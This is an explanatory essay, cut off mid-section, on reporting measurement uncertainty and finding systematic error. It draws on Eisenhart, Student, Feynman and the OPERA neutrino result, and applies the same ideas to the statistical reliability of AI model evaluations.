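# What an experimental report must include for readers to judge its reliability

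## Why a measured value needs a statement of its error

Measurement uncertainty is an estimate of how far a measured value could plausibly be from the truth. Scientists and engineers report it next to the value so that readers can judge how much to rely on that value. Churchill Eisenhart, a statistician at the US National Bureau of Standards, argued for the practice in *Science* in 1968, writing that "a reported value whose accuracy is entirely unknown is worthless."

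Readers can't tell whether a measured value is accurate enough for their purpose unless the report states how large its error could be. Suppose a metal rod must be between 9.7 and 10.3 millimetres wide to fit a machine, and a report gives its width as 10.0 millimetres. If that figure can be wrong by at most 0.1 millimetres, the rod fits and the engineer can install it. If it can be wrong by 1 millimetre, the rod could be anywhere from 9 to 11 millimetres wide and the engineer has to measure it again. Without a stated error, the engineer doesn't know whether to install the rod or remeasure it.

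Leaving the accuracy out also misleads readers, because they will assume one. Eisenhart pointed out that, by the usual conventions of rounding, people take a bare number to be right to within half a unit in its last digit. They would conclude from 10.0 that the width lies between 9.95 and 10.05, however crude the measurement was.

His view is now international practice. Eight international organisations set common rules for metrology, the science of measurement, through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) requires some quantitative indication of a result's quality, because without one nobody can compare the result with other results or with the limits in a specification. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) lists many activities that depend on this indication, including assessing risks and testing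 scientific theories.

How accurate a value must be depends on its use. The 2008 guide gives the example of a steel bar about one metre long. Someone can measure its length to the nearest millimetre without specifying the conditions, but to measure it to a thousandth of a millimetre they must first specify the temperature and air pressure, because the bar's length varies with both at that level. Eisenhart cautioned authors that other people will probably use a published value for purposes its author did not have in mind, some of which may require greater accuracy.

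### Error, uncertainty and the two kinds of error

In metrology, "error" and "uncertainty" mean different things, though they are close in meaning in ordinary speech. The **error** of a result is the difference between the measured value and the true value. It is one fixed number, but usually nobody can know it, because calculating it requires the true value, which is what the measurement is trying to find. The **uncertainty** is an estimate of how large the error could plausibly be, and people can state it without knowing the true value. As JCGM notes, a result with a large uncertainty may happen to be almost exactly right, though no one could know that it was. It is more dangerous when a result has a small stated uncertainty but a large error, which can happen if the people who measured it overlooked something.

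Errors come in two kinds, and the difference between them is what happens on repetition. **Random error** changes from one reading to the next, sometimes up and sometimes down, so that it shrinks when one averages many readings. **Systematic error**, or **bias**, pushes every reading the same way, and averaging leaves it untouched. Eisenhart (1963), in *Realistic Evaluation of the Precision and Accuracy of Instrument Calibration Systems*, put the distinction in symbols. Let $\tau$ be the true value, $x$ a single reading, and $\mu$ the average on which the readings would settle if someone repeated the measurement for ever. Then the error of the reading splits in two:

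$$x - \tau = (x - \mu) + (\mu - \tau)$$

The first bracket is the random error and the second is the systematic error.

The same error can count as random or systematic, depending on who is assessing it. Suppose a technician calibrating a gauge happens to set it slightly high. The error is random to the technician, who might have set it low on another day, but systematic to everyone who then uses the gauge, because it shifts all their readings in the same direction.

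**Precision** is how closely repeated measurements agree with each other, and **accuracy** is how closely they agree with the true value. Eisenhart illustrated the difference with R. B. Murphy's comparison of measuring to target shooting. A marksman who puts every shot into a small circle is precise, but if the rifle's sights are out of adjustment, that circle may be well away from the bull's-eye, making the marksman inaccurate.

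Some authors use "accuracy" to mean only the absence of bias. Eisenhart objected because a person who relies on a single measurement is exposed to both bias and scatter. He compared two hypothetical measuring processes. One reads 2 units too high on average, and its single readings typically stray about 0.7 from that average. The other has no bias, but its readings typically stray by 2.5. The biased process is better for a single measurement, because about one in ten readings from the unbiased process misses the true value by 4 units or more, and almost none from the biased process does. The unbiased process is better when 12 readings are averaged, because its averages typically stray by only about 0.7, while those from the biased process are still about 2 units too high. Readers therefore need the bias, the spread and the number of readings to judge which result to trust.

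### Why the reader must know the process

Eisenhart's most useful point is that precision and accuracy are properties of the measurement process, not of a single result. Spread describes how the values would vary if the same procedure were repeated, so a single value such as 10.0 has none. When an author gives error limits for one result, those limits describe what is typical of results obtained by that procedure. Readers therefore need a description of the procedure to judge the number.

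The description has to include what the authors counted as a repetition. If one person takes five readings in a minute with the same gauge, their agreement shows how steady that person and gauge were for that minute, but not how a different person would do next month in a colder room. Eisenhart therefore wanted conditions to vary between repetitions over the range that people would meet in practice. He also argued that one cannot regard a procedure as measuring anything until it gives stable, consistent results on repetition.

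### Five readings

Suppose that the engineer measures the rod five times and gets 9.8, 10.1, 10.0, 10.3 and 9.8 millimetres. The best estimate of the width is the **mean**, the sum of the readings divided by their number $n$:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i = \frac{9.8 + 10.1 + 10.0 + 10.3 + 9.8}{5} = \frac{50.0}{5} = 10.0$$

The **standard deviation**, $s$, measures how widely single readings spread around their mean:

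$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}{n-1}}$$

The deviations from the mean are −0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.3 and −0.2. Their squares are 0.04, 0.01, 0, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.18. Dividing by $n - 1 = 4$ gives 0.045, and the square root of that is 0.21.

Eisenhart explains the division by 4 instead of 5 by starting from pairs of readings. Precision is about how close readings are to one another, so a natural way to measure it is to take every possible pair and see how far apart the two readings are. The five readings form ten pairs, and the average squared difference within a pair is 0.09. Half of that is 0.045, the same figure that came from dividing by 4. Dividing by 5 would amount to pairing each reading with itself as well, which adds five differences of zero and makes the readings look closer together than they are.

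The standard deviation describes single readings, but the engineer will report the mean, and the mean is steadier than any one reading because highs and lows partly cancel. Its own spread is the **standard error**: the standard deviation that the reported value would show if someone repeated the whole exercise, five readings and all, many times over. For a mean of independent readings the formula is

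$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.21}{\sqrt{5}} = 0.09$$

Because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of independent readings, halving it takes four times as many readings. In a 1980 postscript for the National Bureau of Standards, Eisenhart and Ronald Collé warned about readings that agree better within one occasion than between occasions. Treating all such readings as independent makes the standard error too small. It is more realistic to average each day's readings and treat the daily averages as the repetitions.

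The engineer might now report a width of 10.0 millimetres with a standard error of 0.09 millimetres. With limits of 9.7 and 10.3 millimetres, the rod seems to fit. Authors also convert the standard error to other figures, such as a probable error or a confidence interval.

Now suppose that the gauge reads 0.5 too high. The true width is then about 9.5 millimetres and the rod is too thin. Nothing in the five readings reveals this. A correct gauge would have given 9.3, 9.6, 9.5, 9.8 and 9.3, whose mean is 9.5 and whose deviations from that mean are −0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.3 and −0.2, just as before. The algebra shows why. If a constant bias $b$ enters every reading, it enters the mean as well, and it drops out of every deviation:

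$$(x_i + b) - (\bar{x} + b) = x_i - \bar{x}$$

The standard deviation is still 0.21 and the standard error is still 0.09, although the result is wrong by more than five times the standard error. With 500 readings, the standard error would fall below 0.01, and the engineer would report the wrong width with more confidence. The engineer can detect the fault only with evidence from outside these readings, such as a measurement of a reference rod of known width.

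Readers cannot judge how accurate a result is from its standard error alone, so Eisenhart asked authors to give separate bounds for systematic error. But those bounds can cover only recognised effects. According to JCGM, a systematic effect that no one has recognised adds to a result's error but cannot be included in its stated uncertainty.

### An AI evaluation as a measurement

Everything so far applies to tests of AI models. An **evaluation** consists of a set of tasks for a model and a rule for scoring its answers. One question or task is an **item**, a single attempt at an item is a **trial**, and one complete pass through all the items is a **run**. The **grader** determines whether an answer counts as correct. It can be a person, another AI model, or a program, such as one that checks whether the model's code works. In the simplest case, the score is the percentage of items the model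 gets right. AI researchers call this the model's "accuracy", which can be confusing because the percentage is itself a measured value and may be accurate or inaccurate in Eisenhart's sense.

The gauge corresponds to the items, the grader and the **elicitation** together, where elicitation means the prompts, tools, settings and effort that testers use to draw out what the model can do. Changing the items, the grader or the elicitation can change the score even when the model stays the same.

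Evaluations of AI models have random error because models usually produce their answers partly by chance, so a model can pass an item in one run and fail it in the next. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide published in January 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommends several trials per task for this reason. The run-to-run variation is unknown after a single run, because the formula for the sample standard deviation divides by zero when $n = 1$. The differences between items within that run reflect another source of variation.

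The same guide gives an example similar to the misadjusted gauge. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher examined the failures and found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so their results could not be matched exactly. After the team fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold (the software through which a model uses tools and takes actions), it scored 95%. Not all of the 53-point difference was measurement error in the strict sense, because the new scaffold also changed how the model's abilities were elicited, and Anthropic reports only the combined effect. Still, averaging more runs of the original test would not have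 removed the error, because the grader would have kept rejecting correct answers for their rounding.

AI graders can introduce a subtler error, because a grader that favours one model's style will do so on item after item. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding graders reduces this part of the error, but adding items does not. Yet researchers declare one method better than another because it scores 7.4 instead of 7.2 on MT-Bench, a chatbot test with an AI grader, and they almost never report whether the test can distinguish scores that close.

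*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that decisions to release AI agents, safety certifications and claims of legal compliance all rest on such scores, and that each stage behind a score, from writing the tasks to judging the answers, can add systematic error. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to Eisenhart's bureau, reached a conclusion similar to his in *New Report*, a February 2026 notice about statistical methods for AI evaluations. It warned that results are difficult or impossible to interpret and act on when evaluators leave their assumptions unstated or fail to quantify uncertainty properly.

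A report of a measurement, whether of a rod or a language model, has to state how much the results vary when someone repeats the measurement. It also has to state how far the reported value could be from the true value, including errors that repetition cannot reveal, and what the experimenters did about the causes of error they knew of.

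## What the plus-or-minus figure can mean

Scientists often write a result and its error as "a ± b", as in "10.0 ± 0.09 millimetres". The notation has no fixed meaning, so readers can't interpret b unless the author says what it is. The five readings of the rod give at least four possible values for b, and the largest is about four times the smallest.

| What b is | Value (mm) | What it describes |
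|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.21 | How far a single reading typically falls from the mean |
| Standard error | 0.09 | How far the mean of five readings would typically stray if someone repeated the exercise |
| Probable error | 0.06 | The distance that the random error of the mean is as likely to exceed as not |
| Half-width of a 95% confidence interval | 0.26 | The reach, on each side of the mean, of an interval from a procedure that covers the true width in 95% of repetitions |

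The probable error here is 0.6745 times the standard error, and the half-width of the confidence interval is 2.78 times the standard error.

In 1968 Eisenhart listed six ways in which readers interpreted an unexplained "± b", and he could find authors using each one. Many readers took b as the outer limit of the error. Others took it as the standard error or probable error of the result, or as the standard deviation, average deviation or probable error of a single observation. Suppose a report gives the rod's width as 10.0 ± 0.09, and the rod must measure between 9.7 and 10.3 to fit. If 0.09 is an outer limit, the rod fits easily. If it is a standard error, Eisenhart would allow for an error at least three times as large, 0.27, and the rod only just fits. If it is a probable error, he would allow for at least four times as much, 0.36, and the rod may not fit.

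Eisenhart therefore wanted authors to keep the shorthand out of abstracts and summaries, and never to use it without an explanation. He also asked anyone who quotes another author's "± b" without knowing what it means to say so.

### When the spread is the result

The standard error suits a question about an average, but readers with a question about individual cases need the standard deviation, which does not shrink as the number of readings grows.

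Suppose the five readings came from five different rods and the gauge was almost perfect. The 0.21 would then describe how much the rods differ. The average width would still be 10.0, with a standard error of 0.09. But if the widths follow a **normal distribution** (a bell-shaped curve) with a standard deviation of 0.21, about one rod in six is too thick or too thin for the machine. Measuring 500 more rods would give a more precise estimate of the average, but about one rod in six would still be unusable.

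*Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs*, a paper on statistical methods in psychology, suggests the standard deviation as a first choice in clinical work that focuses on one person's performance. An author who reports only the standard error should at least give the number of independent readings, so that readers can multiply the standard error by the square root of that number to get the standard deviation.

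### The probable error

For much of the nineteenth century, the usual figure after the "±" in astronomy and surveying was the **probable error**. Friedrich Bessel introduced the term in 1815 and defined it a year later, according to MacTutor's *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (P)*. He used it for an interval with a 50% chance of containing the true value. An 1853 dictionary gives the example of 20 measurements of an angle that average 50° 27′ 13″. If it is an even bet whether that average is wrong by more or less than two seconds of arc, the probable error is two seconds.

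Half of a normal distribution lies within 0.6745 standard deviations of its centre, so people calculated the probable error of a mean by multiplying its standard error by 0.6745. They had to estimate the standard deviation from the same observations. In 1816 Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out how reliable such an estimate is. With 100 observations, the estimate has an even chance of being within about 5% of the true standard deviation, but it is much less precise with only five.

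The term "probable error" was itself confusing. The statistician Francis Galton called it "absurd" in 1889 because the most probable error, in the ordinary sense of the words, is zero. MacTutor also records an 1852 report to the US Treasury that used the term for the difference between two measurements.

The standard error replaced the probable error in the early twentieth century. Fisher (1925), an influential textbook, said of the older measure that "the common use of the probable error is its only recommendation." Statistical tables were in units of the standard error, so anyone making a careful test had to convert probable errors back to standard errors. Dropping the probable error also lost nothing, since three probable errors are about the same as two standard errors.

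### Why few readings need a wider interval

By then William Sealy Gosset, a chemist at the Guinness brewery in Dublin who published as "Student", had found a deeper fault in the usual calculation, one that also affected standard errors. According to Zabell (2008), in *On Student's 1908 Article "The Probable Error of a Mean"*, the problem arose at the brewery because its materials varied and each series could include only a few experiments.

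The usual method treated the standard deviation estimated from the sample as exact. Student, in *The Probable Error of a Mean* (1908), pointed out that this estimate becomes less reliable as the number of experiments falls, until the resulting judgements "may become altogether misleading". If a few readings happen to lie close together, the standard deviation comes out too small, which makes the interval too narrow and more likely to miss the true value. Other samples give intervals that are too wide, but these do not fully make up for the extra misses.

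Student worked out how far the mean of a small sample is likely to lie from the true mean, measured in units of the sample's standard deviation. He tested his formula by writing the heights and finger lengths of 3,000 criminals on pieces of cardboard, shuffling them, and dealing them into 750 samples of four. The distances he found agreed closely with the formula. For samples of ten, the old method was adequate for moderate distances but gave "a false feeling of security" for large ones. In one case it gave odds of about 7,000 to 1 when the correct odds were about 550 to 1.

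Fisher later rescaled Student's quantity into the form that statisticians use now:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x} - \mu}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

The statistic $t$ is the random error of the mean divided by the mean's estimated standard error. If $s$ were exactly the true standard deviation, $t$ would follow the normal distribution. Because $s$ is an estimate, large values of $t$ are more common than in a normal distribution. The size of this difference depends on the **degrees of freedom**, the number of deviations from the mean that can vary independently. Deviations from a mean always add up to zero. If the first four are −0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0.3, the fifth must be −0.2, so five readings have four degrees of freedom.

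The number of standard errors to allow on each side of the mean is therefore larger for small samples:

| Readings | For a 50% interval | For a 95% interval | Actual coverage of a "95%" interval that uses 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 12.71 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 4.30 | 81% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 2.78 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 2.26 | 92% |
| Very many | 0.67 | 1.96 | 95% |

The factor 0.6745 is correct only in the bottom row. An interval of 0.6745 standard errors each way covers the true value 46% of the time with five readings, and only 38% with two. The correct factor for two readings is exactly 1, which makes the interval run from one reading to the other. Student noted that after two observations, with no other information, there is an even chance that the true mean lies between them. For the rod, the probable error should be 0.07 instead of 0.06, which is a small correction. Using 1.96 for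 the 95% interval would be a worse mistake, because the interval would miss the true value 12% of the time instead of 5%.

Harry Ku, a colleague of Eisenhart's at the National Bureau of Standards, marked the 0.6745 formula as incorrect when the true standard deviation is unknown. Eisenhart asked authors to state the degrees of freedom whenever they calculate a standard error from their data. In his example, limits of ±4.5 kilometres per second are reasonable if long experience with the method has established a standard error of 1.5, but if that figure comes from only ten readings, the limits have to be ±6.5 for about the same risk of error.

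### What the 95% refers to

The percentage in a **confidence interval** describes the procedure that produced the interval. Suppose many engineers each take five readings of the rod with an unbiased gauge whose readings follow a normal distribution, and each calculates a 95% interval from Student's $t$. Their intervals will differ in centre and length, and in the long run 95% of them will contain the rod's true width. One engineer's interval, 9.74 to 10.26, either contains the true width or doesn't, and the engineer can't tell which.

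The 95% describes how often the procedure produces an interval that contains the true width, not the probability that the true width lies between 9.74 and 10.26. Psychonomic Society's *The 95% Stepford Interval* calls the latter interpretation natural but false. Imagine a gauge whose readings are equally likely to fall anywhere within 1 millimetre of the true width, on either side. Someone takes two readings and uses the range between them as the interval. The readings fall on opposite sides of the true width half the time, so this is a valid 50% procedure, but 50% isn't the probability that each particular interval contains the true width. If the readings are 1.5 millimetres apart, the interval certainly contains it, because two readings on the same side can't be more than 1 millimetre apart. If they are 0.01 millimetres apart, the interval very probably misses it.

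To give the probability that a particular interval contains the true width, a statistician has to assume how plausible each width was before the measurement. This Bayesian approach produces credible intervals. The computer scientist Ian Arawjo accepts in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that these differ from confidence intervals, but he considers the difference largely irrelevant to practical decisions because the two usually converge in large datasets. He is probably right about the average of many readings. The difference matters more when data are few, or when the reader knows something that the calculation ignores, for example that the factory discards every rod thinner than 9.9 millimetres.

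Other misreadings are more serious. A 95% interval for a mean describes uncertainty in the mean, not the range that holds 95% of single readings. With 500 readings as variable as the engineer's five, more than nine in ten would fall outside the interval. If the study is repeated with large samples, an average of about 83% of the new means will fall inside the first study's interval, not 95%, because the first mean and the new one both vary. The 95% also holds only if the measurements are unbiased. If the gauge reads 0.5 too high, nearly all of the engineers' intervals will miss the true width.

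### How researchers read error bars

On a chart, the "± b" becomes an **error bar**, a line that extends above and below each plotted value. Sarah Belia and colleagues (2005), in *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, tested whether people who had published journal articles in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine could read error bars. They invited these researchers to a website that showed two means with error bars, and asked them to adjust the figure until the difference between the means was just statistically significant at the 5% level. At that level, if there were really no difference, chance would produce a difference at least that large 5% of the time.

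The 473 responses suggested that many leading researchers had severe misconceptions. They did not adequately distinguish confidence-interval bars from standard-error bars, although bars for 95% confidence intervals are about twice as long in large samples. They also overlooked whether the two means came from separate groups or from the same people measured twice. When researchers compare people with themselves, each person's usual level cancels out, but the error bars on the separate means still include differences between those levels. People chose whether to take part, so the study can't establish how common these mistakes are among all scientists, but it does show that some researchers who publish papers with error bars misunderstand them.

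Students seem to have similar difficulties. In *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, researchers gave students graphs without specifying what the error bars represented, and only a handful noticed.

### Overlapping intervals

Many people compare two results by checking whether their intervals overlap, and conclude from an overlap that there is no real difference. This rule is wrong. Suppose that two AI models each answer 1,000 questions, drawn separately and at random from the same large pool. One gets 830 right and the other 870. The standard error of a proportion $p$ from $n$ independent questions is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which gives 1.19 percentage points for the first model and 1.06 for the second. The 95% intervals are

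$$83.0 \pm 2.3 = 80.7 \text{ to } 85.3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 87.0 \pm 2.1 = 84.9 \text{ to } 89.1$$

They overlap between 84.9 and 85.3. But the question is whether the difference of 4 points could easily be due to chance, and the difference has its own standard error:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{1.19^2 + 1.06^2} = 1.59$$

The difference is about 2.5 times its standard error, and its 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 7.1 points. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 80 such comparisons.

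The overlap rule fails because it adds the two errors together, as though the first score were as high as it could plausibly be and the second as low, which seldom happens when the errors are independent. The intervals separate only if the gap exceeds 1.96 × (1.19 + 1.06) = 4.4 points, but a gap of 1.96 × 1.59 = 3.1 points is enough for significance at the 5% level. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* gives a quick rule that the means of two separate groups differ significantly if they are more than about three standard errors apart, provided each group has at least ten measurements and the standard errors are similar.

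The calculation assumes that the models answered different questions. If both answered the same ones, a paired comparison would be needed.

With standard error bars, the overlap rule fails in the opposite direction. When two bars of equal length just touch, their means are two standard errors apart, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 16% of the time. A reader who takes a small gap between the bars as proof of a difference will often be wrong.

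### Confidence intervals or standard errors on a chart

Arawjo argues that error bars should show confidence intervals because readers treat the ends of any bar as the limits of what is plausible. A bar of one standard error each way covers the true value only about 68% of the time, even in a large sample, so readers become overconfident. Coverage also depends on sample size, falling to 63% with five readings and 50% with two, whereas a properly calculated 95% interval has the same coverage at any size. Arawjo found that when AI developers draw error bars at all, they nearly always use standard errors, often without a clear label. Anthropic, for example, described the bars on some recent results as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Bootstrapping means resampling the data by computer to see how much the result varies. It can produce either a standard error or a confidence interval,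 so readers cannot tell from the label which one the bars show.

However, Belia and colleagues found that researchers misread confidence intervals too. A reader who treats overlapping 95% intervals as evidence of no difference will dismiss real differences. Arawjo acknowledges that two such intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, far stricter than the usual 0.05. He thinks the extra caution is arguably warranted because AI benchmarks are imperfect measures of ability. But longer bars are a poor remedy, because a badly designed benchmark doesn't get longer bars than a good one.

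Standard errors are also more convenient for further calculation. A reader who has them and their degrees of freedom can compare two results or build an interval at any confidence level. Arawjo wants authors to report them too, so the disagreement is mostly about which to plot. Confidence intervals are better for a chart, with the standard errors in the text or a table. For comparing two results, plotting the difference with its own interval is better still. In *Inference by Eye*, Cumming and Finch (2005) advise readers to look for bars that relate directly to the effect of interest.

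### What to state with an interval

The engineer could write, "The mean of five readings was 10.0 mm, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.74 to 10.26 mm (Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom). One person took all five readings of one rod, with one gauge, in ten minutes." This gives the kind of interval and its level, so readers don't have to guess among Eisenhart's six possibilities. It also gives the number of independent observations, the method, and what was allowed to vary.

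The number of observations is easy to inflate. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* recommends reporting the number of independent samples separately from the number of observations. If the engineer measured five rods 100 times each to learn about the whole batch, the sample size would be five, not 500.

The method matters most when samples are small or scores are extreme. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the formula above for proportions gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution, which describes counts of successes, gives a 95% interval from 83% to 100%.

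Readers also need to know what varied between observations, because the interval reflects only that variation. If a tester runs an AI model ten times on the same 50 questions and calculates an interval from the ten scores, the interval doesn't reflect how much the score might change with 50 different questions.

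## Finding and removing systematic error

To find out that the gauge reads 0.5 millimetres too high, the engineer has to change the object on the gauge, the conditions, the person taking the readings, or the gauge itself, because repeating the readings is not enough. Experimenters have several standard methods for doing this. Each finds some errors and misses others, so readers need to know which methods the experimenters used.

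### Calibration and control conditions

**Calibration** means measuring something whose value is already known. If a reference rod is 10.0 millimetres wide and the gauge gives 10.5, the engineer can subtract 0.5 from later readings. The correction has its own error, which shifts every corrected width by the same amount. If the correction comes from five readings that scatter as much as the earlier ones, its standard error is 0.09 millimetres.

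Checking a gauge against one reference rod can't show whether its error is constant or proportional to length. On a 10-millimetre rod, a gauge that always reads 0.5 millimetres too high and one that reads 5% too high both give 10.5. On a 20-millimetre rod, the second gauge gives 21.0, so subtracting 0.5 leaves the result 0.5 too high. Calibration also doesn't detect faults outside the gauge, such as a rod that has expanded in the heat, or later changes to the gauge. A report should therefore give the reference and its uncertainty, the range of values over which the engineer checked the gauge, the date of the check and the size of the correction.

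When the question is about a difference, a **control condition** can remove a bias that nobody has measured. Suppose the engineer wants to know how much a coating thickens the rods, and measures coated rods (average width $A$) and uncoated rods (average width $B$) with the same faulty gauge. The bias $b$ cancels:

$$(A + b) - (B + b) = A - B$$

If the uncoated widths come from someone else's gauge, the two biases differ, and their difference stays in the answer:

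$$(A + b_1) - (B + b_2) = (A - B) + (b_1 - b_2)$$

The physicist Richard Feynman complained about this mistake in *Cargo Cult Science* (1974), an address to graduating students. An experimenter at the US National Accelerator Laboratory had compared his results for heavy hydrogen with someone else's results for light hydrogen, which came from different apparatus. He couldn't get time on the accelerator to measure light hydrogen himself because that wouldn't have produced a new result. Feynman had met the same attitude at Cornell University, where a psychology student wanted to see whether rats would still behave in a known way under new conditions. Feynman told her to repeat the original experiment in her own laboratory first, but her professor refused because someone had already done it.

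A control does not correct the absolute values, and it fails if the two conditions differ in anything besides the factor being tested. If the coated rods are still warm from the oven, the engineer will mistake thermal expansion for an effect of the coating. Readers need the control results, and they need to know whether the experimenters measured both conditions with the same apparatus over the same period.

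### Randomization and blinding

Suppose the engineer measures all the uncoated rods in the morning and all the coated ones in the afternoon, while the gauge drifts upwards by 0.1 millimetres. The coating will seem 0.1 millimetres thicker than it is. **Randomization** means using chance to decide the order of measurement or which rods get the coating. The drift then doesn't tend to favour either group and becomes random error, which the standard error reflects.

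Randomization works even on influences nobody has thought of, but it doesn't remove a constant offset. It also can't separate the effect of the coating from the effect of something that always comes with it, such as the heat of the oven. In a small experiment, chance may also produce a lopsided order. With three rods of each kind, one order in 20 puts all the coated rods last. Authors who say they randomized should state what they randomized, how, with how many rods, and where they departed from the plan.

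Other errors come from the experimenter's expectations. Robert Millikan's measurement of the charge on the electron came out slightly low, according to Feynman, because Millikan used an incorrect value for the viscosity of air. Later experimenters reached the correct value only gradually, each getting a result a little higher than the last. Feynman thought that people who got a number well above Millikan's looked for a reason it might be wrong, while people who got a number close to his didn't look so hard.

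Stigler (1996), in *Statistics and the Question of Standards*, found that the best early chemists working on molecular weights described their experiments in great detail but gave numerical results only for the few runs that matched the favoured answer except in the last decimal place or two. Expectations may also have influenced later measurements in physics. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared thousands of published measurements and found that physicists' results for the same quantity agree better when they were published close together in time, though shared methods could also explain this.

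**Blinding** keeps the people who take or analyse the measurements from knowing which answer to expect. One way is to add a hidden number to the data and remove it only after the analysts have settled every choice. They then can't stop looking for mistakes just because the answer looks right. Blinding does not correct faults in the apparatus. A report should state who was blind to what, when the blinding ended, and what the authors changed afterwards.

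### Changing the apparatus and changing the method

Experimenters can also change one part of the apparatus at a time and see whether the result changes. Bailey cites the physicist N. Ernest Dorsey, who described how scientists vary everything that might plausibly alter the answer, along with some things that probably can't, and vary each by more than they would expect to happen by accident. If the engineer's mean falls by 0.5 when another gauge replaces the first, but doesn't change when another person takes the readings, the two gauges give different readings and at least one is wrong.

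Cherry (1995), a course handout from the University of Waterloo, describes a measurement of gravity in which the experimenters timed rulers falling through an evacuated tube. They used two rulers, calibrated with equal care, and reported 32 drops of each. Because they reported the two sets of results separately, readers can see how much the choice of ruler alone changes the result, which a single average of all 64 drops would have hidden.

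This approach can't find faults in the parts that stay the same, or shifts too small to stand out from the random error. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that changing the room "made no difference". They need the size of the shift and its uncertainty for every change the authors tried, including those that seemed to do nothing.

Using an **independent method** goes further by replacing the whole procedure at once. The engineer could weigh the rod and calculate its width from its mass, length and density. No fault in the gauge can affect that figure, so a disagreement can reveal errors that nobody suspected, although it doesn't show which method is wrong. Agreement is convincing only if the methods are independent. If the gauge and the density value both depend on the same faulty standard, the methods can agree and both be wrong. Bailey points out that nobody can change all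 the apparatus, methods, theory and researchers between measurements, so some doubt always remains. If a second method agreed, the most useful detail a report can add is a list of what the two methods had in common.

### Feynman's standard of disclosure

Eisenhart asked authors for separate bounds on systematic error, and Feynman wanted the evidence behind such bounds. When reporting an experiment, he told the Caltech graduates, "you should report everything that you think might make it invalid." That included other causes that could explain the result and causes that the authors had ruled out with another experiment. He also wanted them to explain how that other experiment worked, so that readers could tell that the cause had been eliminated.

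Feynman's standard is stricter than honesty, because a true statement can still mislead. He had heard an advertisement claim that Wesson cooking oil doesn't soak through food. This was true at one temperature, but at another it soaks through, as every oil does. The advertisement misled people by implying that Wesson was different. Similarly, an engineer who reports a standard error of 0.09 millimetres states a fact, but also implies that the width is right to within a few tenths of a millimetre. If nobody has checked the gauge, that implication is unfounded, and Feynman would want the engineer to say so in the report.

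Feynman's main example of good practice was an experiment with rats, which he attributed to "a man named Young" in 1937. Young had a long corridor with doors along both sides. The rats came in through the doors on one side and found food behind a door on the other. He wanted them to learn to go to the third door along from wherever they started, but they went straight to the door where the food had been the time before. He repainted the doors so that they all looked and felt alike, used chemicals to change the smell after each run, and then covered the corridor so that the rats couldn't see the lights and layout of the laboratory. After each change, the rats could still find the old door. He finally discovered that they recognised the place by the sound of the floor under their feet, so he set the corridor in sand. The rats then had to learn the rule about the third door. If he relaxed any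 one of these precautions, they could find the old door again.

That last detail shows a weakness in changing one thing at a time. Repainting the doors made no difference because the rats used whichever clue was left. An experimenter who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that rats don't use the look or feel of a door. Young could see the effect of each clue only after he had removed them all and then restored them one by one. Tests of AI models have the same problem when a model can find the right answer without the ability the test is supposed to measure.

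Feynman said that later researchers never cited Young and went on running rats as before, which he took as a sign of bad science. For years, people looked for Young's paper without success, as *Feynman’s Maze-Running Story* describes. None of the papers by Paul Thomas Young, a well-known animal psychologist and the obvious candidate, match the story. In 2023 a reader found a 1935 textbook that described research at the University of Michigan, where John F. Shepard had studied what he called "floor cues" for decades. One of his students, Quin Curtis, covered a concrete floor with 1.5 inches of sand, and the rats did much worse. Feynman's "Young" was probably Curtis, whose theses date from 1931 and 1936. The match isn't exact, since Curtis used a maze built from repeated units, and nobody has found a document that connects him with Feynman.

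The history partly supports Feynman's complaint, because hardly anyone cited the work. But Shepard was a perfectionist who published almost none of the checks by his group that Feynman admired. When he finally submitted a long account in 1959, a journal editor rejected it, saying that psychologists had long known about floor cues. So later experimenters may have neglected the controls mainly because they had never read about them.

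### The neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In September 2011 physicists reported that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, had travelled faster than light (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam*). They had timed the neutrinos from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to the OPERA detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would cover the 731 kilometres in 2,439,281 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds sooner, with a statistical (random) error of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 7.4. The combined error was 10.1 nanoseconds, so the effect was six times its uncertainty. Particle physicists normally require an effect of five times its uncertainty before they take a discovery seriously.

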